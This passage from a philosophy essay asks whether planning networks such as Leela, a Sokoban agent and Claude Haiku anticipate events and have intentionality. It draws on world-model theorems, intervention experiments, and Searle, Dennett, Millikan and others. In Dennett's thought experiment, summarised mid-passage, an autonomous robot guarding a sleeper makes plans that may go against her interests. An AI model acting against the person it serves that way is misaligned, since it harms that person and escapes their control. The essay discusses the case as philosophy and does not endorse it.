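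The chess experiment did include a later event outside the network's control, the opponent's reply. If Leela anticipated the reply as it anticipates its own next move, swapping the state of the reply's square should also have had a large effect. Jenner and colleagues found that that square wasn't similarly important, and they aren't sure why. The reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much working out, or hiding the opponent's best reply may leave the first move looking just as good. Whatever the reason, we can learn more from these interventions about how networks prepare for their own acts than about how they prepare for outside events, which are what the bacterium prepares for.

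### What a capable agent must have learned about its world

A theorem approaches outside events from another direction. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent which can reach enough goals with several steps must have learned how its environment responds to its actions. Their assumptions are as follows:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any one to any other. The chance that an action leads to a given state never changes, and there are at least two actions.
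- The agent always sees the whole state, and it makes the same choice in the same circumstances.
- It can be given goals that consist of up to *n* sub-goals in order, or a choice between such sequences.
- For each of these goals, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent.

Let *P* be the chance that a certain action leads from one state to another. Anyone who knows what the agent would choose for each goal can then calculate *P* with an error of at most

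√[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

With *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of 11 steps and 0.07 for goals of 101 steps. Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if it does reasonably well at very long tasks compared with the best possible agent.

A simplified case shows where the information comes from. Suppose that a robot can press a button that sometimes opens a door. We let it press the button 100 times and offer it a choice of two goals: have the door open at most *k* times, or have it open more than *k* times. A competent robot picks whichever is more likely. If it switches from the second goal to the first when *k* reaches about 70, we can infer, without looking inside the robot, that the button works about 70% of the time.

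The theorem doesn't extend to agents that only need to succeed at the next step. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is, and Richens and colleagues prove that its choices put no useful limit on *P*. The theorem doesn't cover *E. coli* either, because nobody can set it new goals.

Richens and colleagues also tested agents in an artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption that agents are competent, but the probabilities recovered from their choices were accurate on average. The error fell as the agents learned to reach longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see everything and to randomness.

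This result is much stronger than the one Virgo and colleagues proved, under which a door wedge has a trivial belief about the door. Here the observer cannot choose the model, because the model has to match the actual probabilities. Saying that an agent that reaches many long goals has learned about its world is therefore more than an "as if" description.

But Richens and colleagues state clearly that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses a model. The theorem would also hold for an enormous table that listed the best action for every goal and situation. Similarly, anyone with a map can work out the speed of trains from a railway timetable, but a passenger can follow the timetable without knowing their speed. Rosen's definition requires a system to change what it does because of what its model predicts, and a table gives an answer without predicting anything. Writers on artificial intelligence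 don't always make this distinction. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" is ambiguous, and that even a rule for choosing actions can be viewed as implicitly containing one.

### What changing a state proves

Intervening on a state can provide evidence that the system uses it, which the theorem does not. If changing the state changes the system's behavior in the way we would expect from the state's supposed content, then the state helps cause that behavior and isn't merely correlated with it.

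Richens and colleagues see a danger of circularity in this kind of argument. To show that a network has a model, researchers alter its supposed model and check that its behaviour changes to match. In their view, assuming that a network adapts sensibly to such changes comes close to assuming that it has a model. This is a fair warning about definitions, but it seems less damaging to the experiments, because the researchers measured whether the network adapted instead of assuming that it would. With boxes in the first layer, the network often failed to adapt.

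A system can use information about what comes later without being directed at the future. The pins on a music box's cylinder correspond to notes it hasn't played yet. A probe could read the whole tune from the pins, and moving a pin changes a later note. The music box therefore passes both the probing test and the intervention test, but nobody would say that it expects the next bar.

Unlike the music box, whose pins are set in advance, the Sokoban network forms its own plan for a puzzle it has never encountered. In some of Bush's examples, it also changed the plan when walls appeared or vanished. This is good evidence that the network anticipates by Rosen's definition, but it won't persuade someone who follows Jonas, because tests of this kind don't show whether the network has anything to lose.

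The tests also don't fully settle what a state means. Researchers name a feature "rabbit" after the texts in which it is active. At the line break, the feature might be a prediction that the next line will end in "rabbit" or an instruction to work towards that ending. On either reading, replacing it with "green" should produce a line that ends in "green".

One way to tell whether a state is a prediction or an instruction is to ask what would count as a mistake. This test gives a puzzling result for the steered poem. "Green" doesn't rhyme with "grab it", so the couplet lacks the rhyme that the person who asked for it wanted. But if the new state was a prediction that the line would end in "green", it was correct, and if it was an instruction, Haiku carried it out.

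## Whether anticipation gives a non-biological system intentionality

Whether Haiku's "rabbit" state is a prediction or an instruction, it seems to concern a word that Haiku hasn't written yet and may never write. It is tempting to argue from this as follows:

1. The network's response is directed at a later event.
2. The event may never happen, and being directed at something that may never happen is a mark of intentionality.
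3. So the network has intentionality.

The problem with this argument is that a kitchen smoke alarm also satisfies both premises. It is directed at fires, and it sounds for burnt toast when there is no fire. But it is directed at fires only because people built and installed it to warn them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that pictures, signposts and words also display intentionality, which seems to come from the minds that produce them. The argument therefore shows at most that the alarm has derived intentionality. If the direction exists only in an observer's description, the alarm has only as-if intentionality.

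To get a stronger conclusion, we have to change step 1 to say that the network is directed at the later event in its own right. The argument is then valid, but its conclusion only restates step 1, because being directed at something in one's own right is just what original intentionality means. All the difficulty is showing that the new step 1 is true.

Whether anticipation gives a system intentionality is harder to settle for machines than for bacteria. Nobody designed *E. coli* to prepare for low oxygen, so the debate is over whether its response has a direction of its own or none at all. A machine usually has makers and users, and their purposes are often enough to explain its apparent direction.

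### Searle's room and the planned rhyme

The American philosopher John Searle thought that no machine could have more than derived or as-if intentionality just by running a program. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980), who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with sheets of Chinese writing and an English rule book that tells him which shapes to hand out when other shapes come in. People outside send him stories and questions, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of the Chinese. Since he does everything a computer running the program would do, he concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding or intentionality.

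According to Searle, we talk as if machines understood things because our tools are extensions of our purposes. We say that an automatic door "knows" when to open, but this doesn't show that the door knows anything.

The argument applies easily to anticipation. Suppose the rule book sets out the calculations of a network that writes Chinese couplets. Searle does the arithmetic, and when he reaches the end of the first line, some of the numbers on his scrap paper correspond to the word that will end the second. He doesn't know that a rhyme is coming, or even that he is writing a poem.

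Critics answered that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system may understand. Searle replied that he could memorise the rules and do the calculations in his head. The system would then be part of him, so if he didn't understand Chinese, it couldn't either. But a part can have a property that the whole lacks. A man of sixty may have a thirty-year-old kidney. The room shows that someone who carries out the calculations needn't expect the rhyme, which is weaker than showing that nothing in the room is directed at it. (Searle is right that his critics haven't shown the opposite.)

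Searle accepts that machines can think, since he counts brains as machines, and he allows that something else with the same causal powers could think too. But he leaves it to science to find out which powers those are, so his argument gives us no way to check whether a particular machine has them.

### Dennett's drinks machine and survival robot

Dennett rejects the contrast between people and machines that Searle relies on. He starts with an American soft-drink machine that goes into a certain state when someone inserts a quarter. A metal slug may put it in the same state, and we call this a mistake only because the machine's makers and users wanted it to detect quarters. Now suppose someone ships it to Panama, where for some years the quarter-balboa coin put such machines in the same state as a quarter. If a local drinks company chooses the machine because it accepts quarter-balboas, that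 state now means "quarter-balboa" and an American quarter counts as a slug, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

Searle could accept all this, since the machine is only an artefact. So Dennett imagines someone who wants to see the 25th century and goes to sleep in a capsule until 2401. She builds a robot to carry the capsule around and protect it. She can't give orders while asleep, so the robot has to find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans, some of which may turn out to be against her interests. Dennett argues that if the robot's plans have only derived intentionality because it exists to protect her, the same must be true of our own thoughts. Natural selection built us to preserve our genes, so our intentionality derives from natural selection.

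*Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) finds four claims in Dennett's discussion: humans lack original intentionality, they have only derived intentionality, the two kinds are not distinct, and original intentionality does not exist. It argues that he fails to establish any of these for the contents of thoughts. The claims are also hard to reconcile, because if the two kinds are not distinct, it is hard to see what having only the derived kind could mean.

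Derived aboutness also normally comes from something that already has aboutness, as the cloud symbol's comes from people who can think about rain. But natural selection, as Dennett insists, has no foresight and represents nothing, so it has no aboutness to pass on. If our thoughts are still about things, then a process without intentionality has produced creatures that have it. That seems a better conclusion to draw from the robot than Dennett's own, and it means that being a product of design or selection doesn't rule out original intentionality, for us or for machines.

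Millikan discusses her differences with Dennett in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* (2021). Both rely on natural selection to understand the mind but reach very different conclusions about meaning. She connects this disagreement with his view that the intentional stance is more basic than the design stance. For Dennett, we have to interpret natural selection's "purposes" just as we interpret a person's, so there is always some freedom in how we read them. On Millikan's theory, a state's history determines what it is for, however anyone interprets it. If she is right, a network's intentionality depends on whether its training is the right sort of history.

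### Whether training is a history of selection

Engineers train a network with a *loss function*, a formula that measures how badly it has done. Suppose a network has a single setting θ and its loss is (θ − 3)². At θ = 1 the loss is 4. The slope there is −4, so raising θ would lower the loss. With a step size of 0.1, the training program raises θ by 0.4 to 1.4, and the loss falls to 2.56. Real networks may have billions of settings, but training adjusts them in much the same way.

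Natural selection would need organisms with different values of θ. If three organisms had θ at 0.9, 1 and 1.1, their losses would be 4.41, 4 and 3.61, and the third would tend to leave the most descendants. In training, no network with θ at 1.4 competed with one at 1, because the program calculated whether to raise or lower θ. Someone who thinks a function requires reproduction and competition could therefore say that training doesn't provide a function.

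This seems too strict. A bird that learns to avoid monarch butterflies doesn't compete with copies of itself either, and it would be odd to conclude that its learning can't give its states a function. In both learning and training, results repeatedly change what the system does until it does better. In Wu's artificial task, for example, most of the network's preparation disappeared when training no longer rewarded the later benefits.

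Dretske, who required individual learning for original intentionality, told Dennett that an artefact could in principle acquire it but couldn't have it when it was created. Fodor objected that this needs a sharp line between the period when a state is acquiring its meaning and the period when it can be mistaken. Many networks do have something like that line, because engineers stop the training and fix the settings before anyone uses the network. Fodor's objection is still a good one for systems that keep learning.

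If training does fix content in Millikan's way, the content may change between stages of training. A language model first learns from texts that people have already written. A "rabbit" state at a line break lowers the loss if the next line ends in "rabbit", and the model cannot affect whether it does. The state would therefore begin as a prediction about somebody else's word. When the model writes its own lines, the same state helps to produce the word. If later training rewards couplets that readers like, the state's function may become to produce a good rhyme.

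This could explain why the steered poem was hard to judge. The "green" state was true by the standard of the early training but not by that of the later training.

Training serves the purposes of the people who choose the loss function. The network itself isn't harmed by a high loss and doesn't benefit from a low one, much as the ant's climb benefits a liver fluke and not the ant. A selectionist who requires the benefits to go to the system's own lineage should therefore deny that the network anticipates in its own right.

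However, whom a response serves doesn't settle what it is about. Shepherds bred sheepdogs for their own profit, but a dog that runs to head off a straying ewe is attending to the ewe and not to the shepherd's income. We can therefore call a network's intentionality "derived" in either of two senses. Its states may exist because of somebody else's purposes, as the dog's herding does, or they may mean what they do because people have agreed on it, as the cloud symbol does. Trained networks are like the dog in this respect. If everybody agreed to call the "rabbit" state "green", the poem would still end in "rabbit". (The word "rabbit" stands for an animal by human convention, but that is true whoever writes it.)

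The comparison with the dog is imperfect, because the dog also has needs of its own and the network doesn't seem to have any.

### Whether a machine needs a metabolism

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, think this lack of needs is decisive, at least for consciousness, their main subject. They take from Rosen the idea that the activity of a whole organism produces and repairs all its parts, and from Bickhard the idea that a representation is correct if acting on it helps to keep such a system going. They conclude that hunger matters to an animal but nothing matters to a robot, however many sensors it has.

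They also argue that computation depends on an observer. Take an electronic gate that outputs 5 volts if both its inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If we let 5 volts stand for "true", the output is true only when both inputs are true, so the gate computes AND. If we let 0 volts stand for "true", the output is true when at least one input is, so the same gate computes OR.

The neuroscientist Ryota Kanai, whose objection they discuss, replies, "A map needs a mapmaker. A mechanism does not." The gate's output depends on its inputs in the same way whatever labels we choose. He seems to be right, and the experiments on planning networks rely on such facts. When researchers change a state in the Sokoban network, the player takes a different route regardless of what anyone calls that state.

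Bishop and Nasuto answer that "the right causal organisation" is an abstract type, so somebody still has to decide which systems belong to it. But metabolism is an abstract type too. Bacteria and elephants both have a metabolism, despite many differences in their chemistry, and biologists have to decide what counts as one. If the need for such decisions makes causal organisation unsuitable as a basis for mind, it makes metabolism unsuitable too.

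Their better answer is that two systems could have the same causal pattern even though only one has anything at stake. A functionalist, who thinks mental states are defined by what they do and not by what they are made of, can reply that if having something at stake changes what a system does, it is part of the causal pattern. If it doesn't, the stake seems as irrelevant as Bickhard thought the lion's ancestry was.

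Bishop and Nasuto don't seem entirely consistent about anticipation. They accept that an AI network, like an economy, might count as anticipatory without being alive, because people can build and maintain its predictive model for it. Elsewhere they write that genuine anticipation presupposes a system with a stake in what happens next. The first view fits Rosen's definition better, but it is hard to square with the claim that nothing in a machine can be correct or incorrect without a metabolism, since we would hardly call something a prediction if it couldn't be wrong.

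One of Bishop and Nasuto's examples is a mobile robot controlled by living rat neurons grown on an array of electrodes. The neurons received signals from the robot's surroundings and sent back commands, but Bishop and Nasuto say the system gave no evidence of agency or understanding. They conclude that this was because it lacked the metabolic organisation of a whole organism. The robot does suggest that living parts aren't enough. But a small culture of neurons lacks much else that a rat has, including the structure of a brain, so we can't tell from this case which of the missing things mattered.

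### A machine with something to lose

Bishop and Nasuto allow that engineers could in principle build a non-biological system with the required organisation, but they don't describe an existing one. They doubt that anybody could build one by gradually adding components, which they compare to reaching the Moon by stacking bricks. Rosen's student Aloisius Louie proved that the kind of closure Rosen attributed to organisms is all or nothing.

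Small steps can still produce an all-or-nothing property. An electrical circuit is either open or closed, and an electrician closes it by adding one wire at a time. Life presumably came from chemistry that wasn't alive. Louie's result may show that no system can be half-closed, but that alone doesn't show that nobody can build a closed one.

In 2017, Di Paolo and colleagues suggested a less demanding standard, under which a robot would be an agent if it developed and maintained a precarious network of ways of sensing and moving. "Precarious" means roughly that the network would decay without continued activity. Such a robot could lose its habits even if it could not die. They thought that no robot had yet met this standard.

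Self-maintenance could give a machine a stake in some outcomes, but the content of its plans would have to come from something else. Suppose technicians maintain one copy of a planning network in a data centre, while another copy controls a robot that has to find materials and rebuild its own parts. When the robot plans a route to spare parts, it is natural to say that the plan matters to it in a way that nothing matters to the copy in the data centre. But if both copies are solving the same Sokoban puzzle, the robot's repairs don't make its plan any more about the boxes, just as the woman's metabolism wasn't what made her will concern events after her death.

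### Directedness without representation

The philosopher Tobias Schlicht thinks part of the trouble comes from treating intentionality and representation as the same thing. In 2018 he proposed that whole agents are directed at things, while states and mechanisms inside them represent things. His examples include marine bacteria that can survive only without oxygen. In the northern hemisphere, tiny magnets inside these bacteria steer them towards magnetic north and away from the oxygen-rich surface. Schlicht holds that the bacterium is directed at oxygen-free water because of its needs, but that the magnets needn't represent anything, since the mechanism is so inflexible.

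He adds that creatures without representations can perhaps be directed only at things that exist. If so, their directedness lacks the feature that step 2 of the opening argument relies on. Such directedness wouldn't cover the warmed *E. coli* either, because in the well-aired vessel there was no fall in oxygen for the cells to be directed at.

A planning network looks like the reverse of Schlicht's bacterium. Its internal states are good candidates for representations, but it isn't obviously a whole agent with a body. Schlicht allows for artificial agents such as robots, but a network that only plays Sokoban on a computer doesn't fit easily into his scheme.

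Sarosiek (2025), in *From simple rules to quasi intentionality*, goes further and proposes an intermediate category for systems that have no central representation at all. A system has "quasi intentionality" if it prepares before a disturbance, improves over time and restores arrangements that worked before. Her example is a simulation based on ants that build barriers out of pine needles. It starts with ten workers on a grid of 30 by 30 cells, and each worker perceives only what is within three cells of it. A worker carrying a needle drops it with probability

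0.1 + 0.4 (ρ/ρ*ₘₐₓ*)²

where ρ is the number of needles nearby and ρ*ₘₐₓ* is the largest number found so far in that run. The probability is 10% where there are no needles, 20% at half the maximum and 50% at the maximum, so existing piles tend to grow. Every 500 time steps, a disturbance cuts the structures by half.

Across 300 runs, Sarosiek reports some building activity before disturbances, a ninefold increase in stability, and an average overlap of 80% between the structures before and after a disturbance. None of this is good evidence of anticipation. The workers receive no sign that a disturbance is coming. The activity before disturbances falls short of Sarosiek's own threshold, and she gives no figure for activity at other times. Her measure of stability counts how long a cell has kept at least one needle, which may rise simply because time passes. And if a disturbance halves every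 pile, most piles will still be in the same places afterwards.

Sarosiek says that the results don't demonstrate prediction or representation, and that the simulated colony's standards of success come from outside it, whereas an organism's come from what it needs to survive. "Quasi intentionality" may be a useful name for this sort of coordination. But a scale of intentionality, which Sims also wants, has to measure how far a system's states are about something, and a system can become better coordinated without its states becoming any more about something.

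### Five verdicts on one network

The five views disagree about machines even when everybody accepts the same experimental results. Take the Sokoban network:

- For someone who thinks that all anticipation lies in the observer's description, the network anticipates only as a manner of speaking. Dennett's version is more generous, because "it is going to push that box round the wall" predicts a lot of behaviour in few words. The verdict depends on whether there is anything more to aboutness than a pattern of that kind.
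- On the predictive-model view, the network anticipates its own later moves, since it has states that correspond to those moves, come before them and guide them. This assumes that a system uses a state if the state guides its behaviour in the right way, and that it needn't benefit from doing so.
- On the selection view, its states are about the coming moves if training counts as a history of selection, because states of that kind led to solved puzzles. If the benefits also have to go to the system's own lineage, the answer changes to no.
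- On the self-maintenance view, the network doesn't anticipate in its own right. Its continued existence doesn't depend on where the boxes go, and this view requires an error to matter to the system that makes it.
- On the view that anticipation requires representing a future outcome, the network qualifies only in part. Its plans affect what it does, but the evidence that it compares outcomes is limited. It would probably also fail a desire test. Once its settings are fixed, nothing we do to make solved puzzles worthless should stop it from pushing boxes. The verdict depends on whether acting for an outcome requires wanting it.

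More experiments could change some of these verdicts. For example, clear evidence that the network weighs up the results of two routes would strengthen the case for its intentionality on the most demanding view, though it would make no difference on the self-maintenance view.

### Consciousness and moral status

Brentano, who made intentionality a central topic in modern philosophy, regarded it as necessary and sufficient for mentality. Someone who agreed with him could add a fourth step to the opening argument and conclude that the network has a mind. That wouldn't show that the network experiences anything, unless we also assume that every mind is conscious.

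In his later work, Searle held that only states that could in principle become conscious are genuinely mental. If he is right, original intentionality implies at least the possibility of consciousness. But this doesn't support an argument from planning to consciousness, because we would have to know whether the network's states could become conscious before crediting it with original intentionality, and we can't learn that from the experiments on its plans.

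Bishop and Nasuto describe a recent example of an argument from behaviour. In May 2026, after long conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, the biologist Richard Dawkins concluded that it was conscious. The neuroscientist Anil Seth objected that intelligence isn't the same as consciousness, and that we can infer little about experience from a machine's good prose, since processes that involve no experience can produce it. An argument from planned rhymes would face the same objection, because it needs the further premise that only a conscious system could plan them.

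Moral status requires a further premise about what makes a thing matter for its own sake. If the capacity to suffer is what matters, we need to know whether the network is conscious, and its ability to plan doesn't settle that. If having a stake in one's own survival is enough, the Sokoban network doesn't qualify but every bacterium does, which few people would accept. Planning would be most relevant if moral status depended on having desires that others can frustrate, but even then the network would have to want its boxes on the targets, not just put them there. Anticipation isn't necessary for moral status either, since a newborn baby in pain matters whether or not it expects anything.
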